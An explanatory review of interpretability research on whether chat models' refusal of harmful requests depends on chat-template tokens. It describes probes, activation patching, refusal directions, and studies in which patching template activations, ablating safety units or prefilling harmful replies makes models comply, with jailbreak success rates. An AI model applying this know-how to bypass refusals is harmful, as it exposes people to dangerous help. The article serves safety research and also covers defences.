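# Does safety training attach refusal to incidental features of the transformer?

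## How a chat model is built and trained to refuse

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation. It is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network practices this prediction on a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this later training that teaches the model to behave as its developer intends and to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with bomb-making or fraud.

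Safety fine-tuning specifies what the model should output, but not which part of the network should recognize a harmful request or what evidence it should use. Some researchers have reported that refusal comes to depend on features unrelated to harm, such as the fixed formatting marks around a user's message. Others have found that it depends on the meaning of the request. Judging between these findings requires some knowledge of how the network turns a request into a reply, and of the tools researchers use to look inside it.

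### From a request to the next token

Nearly all current chat models are decoder transformers, networks that produce text from left to right. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses "How to make a bomb" as a sample harmful request. The request is short enough to follow from start to finish.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that the network learned in pretraining. The model also needs a code for each token's position, because the mechanism that compares tokens captures little about word order without one. Early transformers added a position vector to each token's vector. Meta's Llama models instead take the vectors used in the comparison and rotate each by an angle that depends on its token's position.

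From here on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which passes up through the layers (32 of them in Llama-3-8B). Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Both compute something from the stream and add the result back to it. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a_i^{\ell}$ and $m_i^{\ell}$ are the attention and MLP outputs, then

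$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}.$$

The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the components added to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives this additive structure as one reason transformers are well suited to being analyzed part by part.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads that work in parallel, and at each position a head can draw only on that position and earlier ones. The head scores each of these positions for relevance, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then combines information from the positions in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the stream.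 If a head at the token "bomb" puts most of its weight on "make", the vector at "bomb" would then hold information about building a bomb, rather than only about the word. When no earlier token is relevant, the weights still sum to one, and much of the weight often goes to the first token regardless of its meaning. This pattern is called an attention sink.

The MLP works on each position separately. It uses a matrix multiplication to expand the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, and uses a second multiplication to shrink the result back to the original size. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division in which attention routes and combines information across the text, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. Between these layers, normalization rescales the vectors to keep their size in a range where the network trains and runs stably.

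After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a refusal usually first appears in a single token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that each model studied opens its refusals with a small set of stock phrases. Refusals from Google's Gemma 2B generally begin with "I", as in "I cannot", and the probability of that token was a good enough proxy for the probability of refusal.

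### The chat template

Before the user's text reaches the network, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. The final position in the prompt is therefore almost never the user's last word. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for Llama 3, which is shown below with the bomb request filled in and the special tokens described in words.

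| Order | Content | Part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker for the beginning of the text | BOS token |
| 2 | Marker that opens a role header | System part |
| 3 | The word "system" | System part |
| 4 | Marker that closes the header | System part |
| 5 | Double line break | System part |
| 6 | The developer's standing instructions (many tokens) | System part |
| 7 | End-of-turn marker | System part |
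| 8 | Marker that opens a role header | User part |
| 9 | The word "user" | User part |
| 10 | Marker that closes the header | User part |
| 11 | Double line break | User part |
| 12 | "How to make a bomb" (several tokens) | User part |
| 13 | End-of-turn marker | Template region |
| 14 | Marker that opens a role header | Template region |
| 15 | The word "assistant" | Template region |
| 16 | Marker that closes the header | Template region |
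| 17 | Double line break | Template region |

Many models place a BOS ("beginning of sequence") token before every input. The system part of a Llama 3 prompt is optional, but according to Meta, the prompt always ends with the last user message followed by the assistant header.

The template region is the text between the end of the request and the first token of the reply. Here it consists of five tokens, which are the same for every request. The vectors at those five positions do change with the request, because attention can carry information forward into them. The markers before the request can't hold any information about it, since no position draws on later ones, so Leong and colleagues study only the closing part of the template. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the double line break in row 17. To affect that prediction, information about the harm in "How to make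 a bomb" must reach that position, either directly from the words of the request or through the other four template tokens.

### What safety fine-tuning adjusts

Developers combine several kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning they show the model harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, and adjust its weights to make those replies more probable. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

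$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i l(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j l(x_b^j, y_a^j),$$

where $l$ is the negative log-probability of the target reply, the first sum runs over harmful requests $x_h$ with refusals $y_r$, the second runs over benign requests $x_b$ with answers $y_a$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the refusals count. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of more than 100,000 such pairs covering writing, instruction following and safety. For the safety pairs, the developers used a system prompt to get their own model to refuse, and took that refusal as the chosen reply in preference to one written by a person. In reinforcement learning the model writes replies of its own, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring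 replies likelier while penalizing drift from the starting model.

All of these losses depend only on the model's outputs and contain no term for an attention head, a layer or a position in the template. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to the same replies have the same loss, even if one bases its refusal on the meaning of "make a bomb" and the other on some feature that merely accompanied harmful requests in the training data. Some pretrained models already refuse a good share of harmful requests, so fine-tuning can strengthen an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

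In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied how much the internal route to refusal can vary. They trained three pretrained models to refuse, each in three ways: with plain supervised examples, with supervised examples that included written reasoning, and with a preference method called ORPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, an attention head had the dominant effect on refusal after plain supervised training, and a late MLP did after training on reasoning, while ORPO spread the effect over many MLPs. This is decent evidence that the training method shapes the route. But the three versions also behaved quite differently. On one set of harmful prompts, attacks succeeded about 34%, 7% and 1% of the time, respectively, so the result does not show that different routes can produce identical behavior.

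### Probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal vectors. Suppose they run a few hundred harmful and harmless requests through Llama 3, save the vector at the final template token in a middle layer, and fit a weighted sum of its entries that is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. If the sum sorts new requests correctly, the vectors at that token and layer contain information about harm, or about something that goes along with harm in those requests. A standard check is to refit the probe on random labels, because if it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy comes from its own flexibility.

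A probe cannot establish that the model uses the information it detects, because later layers may not draw on it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a probe for truth and a task of answering "True" or "False". They broke the model's internal vector into thousands of component features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that weighed heavily in the probe but had little influence on the model's answer flipped 6% of answers, against 1% for random features. Removing features that mattered to both flipped between 13% and 27%, depending on how many were removed. In repeated runs on resampled data, the difference between features that mattered to both and those that mattered mainly to the probe was smaller, about 10.5% against 5.9%, but in the same direction.

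Conversely, a failed probe is poor evidence that a place in the network does not affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects and found middle-layer positions that influenced the count, although a probe could barely read the count there.

### The refusal direction

An even simpler way to get a direction out of the vectors is to subtract averages. Take the mean vector over harmful requests, $\mu_i^{\ell}$, and over harmless ones, $\nu_i^{\ell}$, at the same layer $\ell$ and position $i$:

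$$r_i^{\ell} = \mu_i^{\ell} - \nu_i^{\ell}.$$

If the vectors had only two entries, with a harmful mean of (3, 1) and a harmless mean of (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), so the means would differ only along the first axis. This difference shows only a correlation, much as a probe does. It is a "refusal direction" only if adding or removing it changes whether the model refuses.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Using only 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, they found a single direction in each model's activations that affects refusal. Suppressing this direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

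The finding prompted much of the later work on refusal, but it has two limits that bear on where refusal happens. Arditi and colleagues looked for candidate directions only at the template positions after the request, so they did not test whether the request's own tokens would have worked as well. Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only thing that does. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since reported distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

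### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal state from one run with the state from another run to see whether the output changes. Leong and colleagues illustrate it by pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to read a book". The model processes the harmless request, and the researcher saves its internal states. It processes the harmful request, and the researcher notes the probability that it complies. Then it processes the harmful request again, but with one state, say the vector at the word "assistant" in some layer, overwritten by the saved one. Everything downstream of the swap recomputes as usual. The indirect effect is the patched metric minus the unpatched one:

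$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid h \leftarrow h') - m(x).$$

Here $x$ is the harmful request, $m$ the probability of compliance, $h$ the state in question and $h'$ its value from the harmless run. If compliance rose from 0.02 to 0.70, the indirect effect would be 0.68, and the model's decision on that request would clearly depend on the state at that position. Barez and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their effects have the opposite sign. Patching can show that the model uses information that a probe can only show is present.

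The choice of prompts determines what activation patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in". This locates the states that handle the landmark, but not where the model registers that the sentence is English, because both sentences are. Prompts about bombs and books differ in topic as well as in harm, so a refusal experiment needs many pairs, or closely matched ones, before its result can be attributed to harm. Even then, the result holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

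The direction of a patch also determines what it shows. The original state was necessary for refusing if replacing it with one from a harmless run stops the refusal in a harmful run, while a state from a harmful run is sufficient if inserting it into a harmless run produces a refusal. Neither result implies the other. If two parts of a network can each trigger refusal on their own, disabling one may change little. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of a lost effect. A patch that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a state plays no part.

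The metric can also be a weak point. Generating and grading a full reply for every patch is slow, so Leong and colleagues measured compliance at the last layer with a difference-in-means probe. The probe separated harmful from harmless inputs with 98.7% accuracy, but a patching result scored this way depends partly on the probe and needs to be checked against the model's actual replies.

An effect measured at one site in a network may change when something else in the network changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) argue in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one site at a time generally cannot show whether it does, because it never produces the combinations of states in which two parts would interact. They ran the missing combinations on a well-studied group of attention heads that helps GPT-2 small, an old, small model, complete sentences with the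 right name. When they changed an upstream head, another head's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. That is reassuring for this circuit, but it would take an equivalent test to show the same for refusal in a modern chat model.

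## What it means for a behavior to rely on an incidental structure

A structure is incidental to a behavior if it is unrelated to why anyone wants the behavior. Developers want a chat model to refuse "How to make a bomb" because the answer could help someone hurt people, and the double line break that ends the Llama 3 template has nothing to do with that. A behavior relies on a structure if the behavior fails when someone moves, removes or changes the structure while the meaning of the input stays the same. If Llama 3 answered the bomb request without the line break, but otherwise worked normally, its refusal would rely on an incidental structure.

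That is a strong claim, and it is easy to mistake evidence for something weaker as evidence for it.

### Four claims and their tests

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Information about harm is present at the structure | A probe reads it there on new requests, and does much better than a probe fitted to random labels |
| The model uses the information there | Changing that information, and nothing else, changes whether the model refuses |
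| Refusal fails without the structure | With the structure moved, removed or altered and the request unchanged, the model answers harmful requests |
| The structure is incidental | No experiment can settle this; it depends on why the behavior is wanted |

The claims about presence and use follow Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), which turns criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests for neural networks. Harding tests for use by removing the information that probes can find in an internal state, leaving the state otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the model does worse. Harding also requires that a state be able to misrepresent the property, because mistakes in the state should help explain mistakes in the behavior. A template state would meet that condition if it represented a disguised bomb request as harmless and so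 led the model to answer it.

Information can be present in a model without determining its behavior. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examined models that had become less safe after further fine-tuning on harmless data. The signal for refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and went higher. Activation patching traced the change in behavior mainly to the final layers.

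A part of a network can also be enough to produce an effect without being needed for it. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *One Offset, Many Models*, studied 31 small models that various groups had fine-tuned to answer questions by picking a label. They split each model's weight changes into a constant part, which adds the same vectors whatever the prompt, and a part that depends on the prompt. In 20 of the 22 models that had gained between 8 and 25 points of accuracy, the constant part alone raised accuracy by 4.5 to 10.7 points. But without it, the models kept a median of 94% of their gain.

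Testing whether refusal fails without a structure requires a control, because removing part of a prompt can make a model's responses worse in general. If a model without its template replies to every request with gibberish, its failure to refuse is little evidence that refusal in particular relied on the template. The test is more informative if the model still answers ordinary questions well but no longer refuses harmful ones.

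Whether a structure is incidental depends on the behavior. The marker that shows who is speaking is incidental to refusing requests for bomb instructions, which are harmful whoever makes them, but not to obeying the developer over the user, which depends on who is speaking. Closeness to the start of the text would be incidental to both behaviors, though *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models use it as a shortcut for distinguishing the developer from the user.

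### Two models that refuse the same prompts

Imagine two models that both use the Llama 3 template. At the last position of the prompt, Model A looks back over the words of the request and works out whether they ask for something harmful. In Model B, earlier layers collect the same information in the vector at the word "assistant", and the refusal mechanism reads only that vector. Let $H(r)$ be 1 if the request $r$ is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let $s(x)$ be what Model B reads from the full prompt $x$. Then

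$$\text{A refuses} \iff H(r)=1, \qquad \text{B refuses} \iff s(x)=1,$$

and $s(x)=H(r)$ whenever the template has its usual form.

Neither the training loss nor any benchmark that uses the template can distinguish these models. A probe at "assistant" might succeed on both, since Model A could hold information about harm there without using it. Patching the vector at that token would show that Model B uses it, but not whether B could still refuse if the token were moved.

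Suppose a tester leaves the request unchanged but moves the word "assistant" before it and ends the prompt with some other cue for a reply. No position can use information from later ones, so the vector at "assistant" is now the same whether the user asks about bombs or books. Model B must therefore refuse both requests or answer both, while Model A still refuses the one about bombs and answers the one about books. Model B's refusal depended on both the meaning of the request and the position of one token, but ordinary prompts only varied the meaning.

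Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, ran a real experiment with the same logic. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use location. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like this a shortcut, meaning that it works on test data that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They add that a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same detectors across the whole image. The architecture therefore helps determine which shortcuts a network can learn.

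### The argument for expecting reliance

Nothing so far implies that real models resemble Model B. The case for expecting them to has three premises:

1. Fine-tuning settles on small, easily learned changes that fit the data.
2. Pretraining leaves structures that are always present and easy to read.
3. The training data rarely separate a rule about meaning from a rule about structure.

If all three are true, a mechanism that runs through a convenient structure would be easy to learn, and training would seldom penalize it.

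### Small changes

The most direct evidence that fine-tuning makes simple changes comes from models trained on one narrow topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 of these, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, while others had learned to give risky financial advice or to play a word-guessing game. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they subtracted one model's middle-layer vector from the other's and averaged over the samples:

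$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\right).$$

When the researchers translated this average difference into tokens, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most revealing position were relevant to the training topic. If training had changed only how a model handles cakes, the average should have had nothing to do with cakes. Adding the difference to a model's activations also made the model write text resembling its training data. An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. Without the results, an agent did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

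The shift also causally affected the models' predictions. In three of the smaller models, the researchers replaced the activations along the direction of the shift with the original model's values. All three then became worse at predicting their fine-tuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a constant bias toward cakes lowers the loss when every training document is about cakes.

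Other experiments suggest that the change is often nearly constant across inputs, which an average alone can't show. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned single layers of Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They compared the vectors that LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that nearly all of them lay along a single line.

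Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tested this more widely, on 18 models and 26 tasks and behaviors. Replacing what LoRA added with its average kept about 85% of the gain. On 17 of the tasks, they also trained one constant vector per layer from scratch. Mean accuracy on those tasks was 0.620 before training, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.746 with the trained vectors. As with Dang and Ngo's models, the constant was not strictly necessary, since removing it left 61% to 84% of the gain on those tasks, depending on how they removed it.

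Some of these changes are very simple. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train constant vectors that improve reasoning. The vector in the last layer acted mostly on the first token of the reply, making words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Refusals also tend to open with a few stock words, so a similar change could plausibly produce part of the effect of safety training.

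The superficial alignment hypothesis similarly holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose a version for safety. They argue that a model able to carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge it needs, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing, along with some standard refusals. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they removed the 1.4% of units they had identified as serving only safety. The average success rate of harmful requests rose from 15.5% to 86.5%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 3.6 points. Refusal in this model evidently needs a small set of units, but those could be the units that recognize harm. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes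 that superficial knowledge makes up a large part of alignment but not all of it.

Using this evidence to predict how models learn to refuse has two problems. The first is that safety fine-tuning is usually part of broad chat training, where signs of a constant shift are much weaker. When Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three models, they found no trace as clear as those from narrow training. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the narrow training data was enough to make their agent fail. The second is that even narrow training does not affect all inputs equally. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), fine-tuning shifted activations roughly three to five times as much on prompts from the fine-tuning domain as on neutral ones.

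The other, more serious problem is that a small change need not attach to anything incidental. A constant vector is the same whether the prompt is about bombs or books, so, as Dang and Ngo point out, any difference between the answers must come from the original network's computation. Safety training of this kind might connect refusal to an understanding of harm that was already there. There is good evidence that fine-tuning can work through small changes, but it fits Model A as well as Model B.

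### Structures that are easy to read

The first token, which often serves as an attention sink, and the closing template tokens are present in every conversation. Developers often introduce the template only during fine-tuning, but every example from then on includes it. A mechanism that uses one of these tokens has a fixed target, whereas the words that make a request harmful can appear anywhere in it and take many forms.

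However, these tokens carry no information about the request by themselves. The first token comes too early to reflect it, and a template token holds only what the network has already computed and moved there. Pretraining may also make meaning easy to read. Gröger and colleagues tested checkpoints from OLMo-2-7B's pretraining run of nearly four trillion tokens. After only nine billion tokens, a constant shift could raise accuracy on three text classification tasks from 0.57 to 0.86. If harm is about as easy to classify as those texts were, the model more plausibly uses a fixed token to store or pass on its verdict than as a substitute for reading the request.

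### Training data that fit both rules

A model can learn a shortcut when the shortcut also fits the training data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its guess on how common pneumonia was there. Safety data can allow a similar shortcut. If the same template follows every request in training, the examples fit "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests that this template follows" equally well.

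The comparison with X-rays is imperfect. The metal token helped predict the diagnosis, but the template follows both harmless and harmful requests, so its presence doesn't help predict whether to refuse. Safety data also vary in wording and topic, so many crude rules fail during training. These differences are evidence against a model that refuses merely because the template is there, but not against Model B, which handles every variation in the request correctly and fails only when the template changes.

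### Every computation happens somewhere

Suppose an experiment finds that patching the last template token switches refusal off. The same patch would also work on Model A, because any decision to refuse has to reach the position that predicts the reply. Any network that refuses must compute refusal somewhere, so finding the place does not show that the behavior relies on it.

Wang and colleagues trained a single vector to make a model choose risky options if the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. They always added the vector to the last token before the model's output, and it produced both behaviors with almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The effect disappeared when they restored, in every layer, the last token's original attention queries, which help determine which earlier tokens it draws information from. The vector probably worked by changing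 these queries, so the behavior depended on a trigger elsewhere in the prompt even though the vector was added only at the last token.

Similarly, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that changing a model's behavior by editing a chosen component does not show that the component is necessary for the behavior or the best one to edit.

A more informative experiment is to replace Llama 3's closing template with the plain text "Answer:" and repeat the patching. If the model still refuses the bomb request and patching now locates the computation at the colon, the computation has moved to the new last position and refusal did not rely on the template. If the model answers the bomb request but still handles ordinary questions well, its refusal relied on the template, a kind of dependence that Leong and colleagues call anchoring.

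## The chat template as the place where refusal is decided

Leong and colleagues argue that chat models decide whether to refuse mainly from the template region, the fixed tokens between the request and the reply, and draw much less on the request directly. They call this template-anchored safety alignment. They tested six chat models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They paired harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with harmless requests that had the same number of tokens, so that every position in one prompt had a counterpart in the other.

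### Two routes to the last position

Leong and colleagues first measured where attention heads look from the last template token, the one that predicts the start of the reply. Let $\alpha_R$ be the attention that a head gives to region $R$, averaged over the prompts. The shift for that region is

$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}.$$

The largest shifts in attention across heads tended to be toward the template region and away from the request. For example, one head in layer 17 of Llama-3-8B attended mostly to the noun "tea" in a harmless request, but to the template word "assistant" when the request was harmful.

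The averages are less striking. In Llama-3-8B the request lost 0.05 of the attention and the template gained 0.045. In Llama-2-7B the request lost 0.178, but the template gained only 0.025, and nearly all the rest went to the first token of the whole prompt. Attention weights also measure only how much a head attends to each token, not whether the information it takes from that token affects the reply.

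There is an obvious objection to the whole idea, which is that a decoder has no choice. Whatever the model decides about a request has to pass through the last tokens before the reply. This is true of the very last position, but not of the template tokens before it. Leaving aside the tokens before the request, an attention head at the last position $T$ adds up

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{request}} A_{T,i}\,v_i \;+\; \sum_{\substack{i \,\in\, \text{template} \\ i < T}} A_{T,i}\,v_i \;+\; A_{T,T}\,v_T,$$

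where $A_{T,i}$ is the attention weight on position $i$ and $v_i$ is the value, the information that the head takes from there. The first sum is a direct route from the words of the request. Nothing in the architecture forces the model to use the second.

Leong and colleagues compared the two routes by activation patching. They ran each harmful request and replaced the values in one region with those from the request's harmless counterpart, leaving the other region alone. They never patched the last position. They added heads one by one, starting with those that mattered most when both regions were patched at once, and scored the results with their compliance probe.

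Swapping the template's values in a few heads moved the score a long way toward compliance. Swapping the request's values moved it much less, and in most of the models a wide gap remained however many heads were patched. So the models leaned toward complying when the template held values from a harmless request, even though the last position could still read the harmful words directly. One would expect this of Model B, the imaginary model that reads harm from a template token, but not of Model A, which reads it from the request.

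This is good evidence against the simple form of the objection. The request may still matter a lot, since any information the template tokens hold about harm came from it. The template tokens may also just be a convenient place for a network to combine information, whatever the decision, because they can draw on the whole request and have little content of their own to process.

In a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, Leong and colleagues compared "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", each followed by a closing quotation mark. Patching at the quotation mark had strong effects in the middle layers, much like patching in the template region. They connect this to earlier findings that language models store information at punctuation marks. One pair of prompts is weak evidence, but if the result holds generally, refusal depends on whatever tokens without content of their own follow the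 request, and the template tokens play this role because they are always there.

### Replacing what the template holds

Leong and colleagues also let the models write full replies, and at every step replaced the template values in a chosen share of heads with values from a harmless request. On a second set of harmful requests, the models then complied about as often as under three established attacks, or more often. The difference was largest for the two Llama 3 models, which had resisted some of those attacks well. But this experiment patched the last position, so it can't be used to answer the objection about forced use, as the first one can.

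The patch also carries information beyond whether the request is harmful. When asked for tips on bullying a child, the patched Llama-3-8B began its reply with "A simple math problem!" and then gave the tips. The opening presumably came from the harmless request that supplied the values. The patched model may therefore comply partly because its summary of the task has changed, and not only because a signal for harm is gone. Requests matched in length but not in topic can't separate these explanations.

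Attacks that leave the network untouched seem to act on the same positions. In Llama-3-8B, Leong and colleagues fitted a harm probe at each layer and template position, then ran harmful requests disguised by various attacks. At every template position, successful attacks lowered the share of states that the probes classed as harmful. When an attack failed, that share started low at the last few positions but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of an undisguised harmful request. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the patching results.

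If refusal depends too much on an assessment of harm made before the reply begins, checking for harm during the reply should help. Leong and colleagues applied a harm probe from the template region to each token as the model generated it. Whenever the probe's score passed a threshold, they added the harm direction to the model's activations, which tends to trigger a refusal.

| Model | Test | Attack success before | Attack success after |
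|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Role-play prompt written by hand (AIM) | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Machine-generated suffixes (AmpleGCG) | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Requests rewritten by another model (PAIR) | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Role-play prompt written by hand (AIM) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Machine-generated suffixes (AmpleGCG) | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Requests rewritten by another model (PAIR) | 56.6% | 16.2% |

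These improvements are large, but they are weak evidence for anchoring, because a second check on the text of a reply would probably catch many harmful replies whatever their cause. Leong and colleagues also reported only attack success, not how often the altered models refused harmless requests. They acknowledge that the method leaves the learned shortcut in place because it does not change the model's weights.

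### Putting the template into the middle of a reply

Another way to test the template is to move it, which *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) did with replies that were already harmful. The researchers had the model under test continue a harmful reply that another model had begun. Chat models often continue such replies, because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. When the harmful opening was 500 tokens long, Gemma-2-9B broke off and refused in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four sets of requests.

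Zhang and colleagues then re-inserted the assistant header, the template tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. Their method needs no training. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, it copies the conversation so far, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the method shows it to the user and stops the reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original reply.

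They also tried a version that generates no text and instead applies a linear probe for harm to the model's internal state at one token of the inserted header. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B, with the range over the four sets of harmful requests. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording.

| Method | Refusals after a 500-token harmful opening | XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
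|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Fine-tuning to break off harmful replies | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Re-inserting the header and letting the model write | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Re-inserting the header and applying the probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The effect also appears beyond small open models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening. When Zhang and colleagues re-inserted the header, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after a 500-token opening.

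To find out where harm is easiest to detect, they cut harmful and harmless replies at every 25th token up to the 500th, which gave 600,000 training examples. They fitted one probe to the inserted header and another to the last token of the reply. Across model families, the header probe was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out examples and consistently more accurate than the other probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, the word "assistant" tended to work best. Every header token worked far better than an inserted line break, so adding an arbitrary empty token isn't enough to get the same effect.

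Those accuracy figures may overstate how well the method works. The harmful replies came from a GPT model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, while the harmless ones came from other collections, so a probe could partly have learned to recognize one model's style. The harmful openings in the table also came from a fine-tuned GPT model. But style can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also did well when Gemma-2-9B had written the harmful text itself in response to disguised requests. Attack success, averaged over four attacks, fell from above 50% to 2%.

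The re-insertion experiment is closer to a test of reliance than patching is, because it changes the prompt's structure but leaves the harmful text unchanged. The model usually refuses when the header is re-inserted and otherwise continues its reply. In Gemma, however, the inserted tokens also close the current turn and open a new one, which recreates the situation in which the model learned to refuse. The new turn, rather than the header tokens themselves, could therefore cause the refusal. Asking the model whether its reply was harmful also worked at least as well as re-inserting the header, so the header is only one way to bring out the model's recognition of harm.

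Fine-tuning shows even more clearly that recognizing harm is separate from refusing, because information about harm remained at the header whether or not the model acted on it. After 1,000 steps of training Gemma-2-9B on ordinary instructions, the header probe still detected more than 99% of harmful replies at a depth of 100 tokens. After training on harmful replies, which is meant to remove refusal, it still detected about 90%.

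### The end of the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a fixed group of tokens marks where the reasoning ends. These tokens form a second template boundary, just before the answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) report in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* that in some of these models the tendency to refuse drops sharply at this boundary.

Researchers trained a probe on 256 examples to predict refusal from the last layer at the final position before the answer, and it was more than 95% accurate. They then applied it to every earlier token and called the resulting probability the refusal score. When poorly aligned models, such as versions of Qwen-7B and Llama-8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, processed harmful requests, the score rose during the reasoning and plateaued at about the same level as in well-aligned related models. It then dropped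 abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer, and the models tended to comply. In safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning, the score dropped little or not at all. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads. They passed each head's output through the probe separately and found a few heads, mostly in deeper layers, that strongly lowered the refusal score. Silencing about 3% of heads brought attack success below 10%. This is stronger evidence than the probe curves because the intervention changed actual replies. But they gave no scores on ordinary tasks for the altered models, and they silenced no more than 3% of heads when generating text because larger cuts can make the output collapse. Some of the fall in attack success could therefore come from damage to the model, which also reduces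 harmful answers.

The size of the drop was useful for choosing training data. From a set of 40,000 safety examples, the researchers picked the 700 with the largest difference between the plateau and the final score. Fine-tuning on these reduced attack success on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0% in the Llama-based model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the Qwen-based one. Fine-tuning on the full set lowered the rates somewhat further, to 2.5% and 1.0%.

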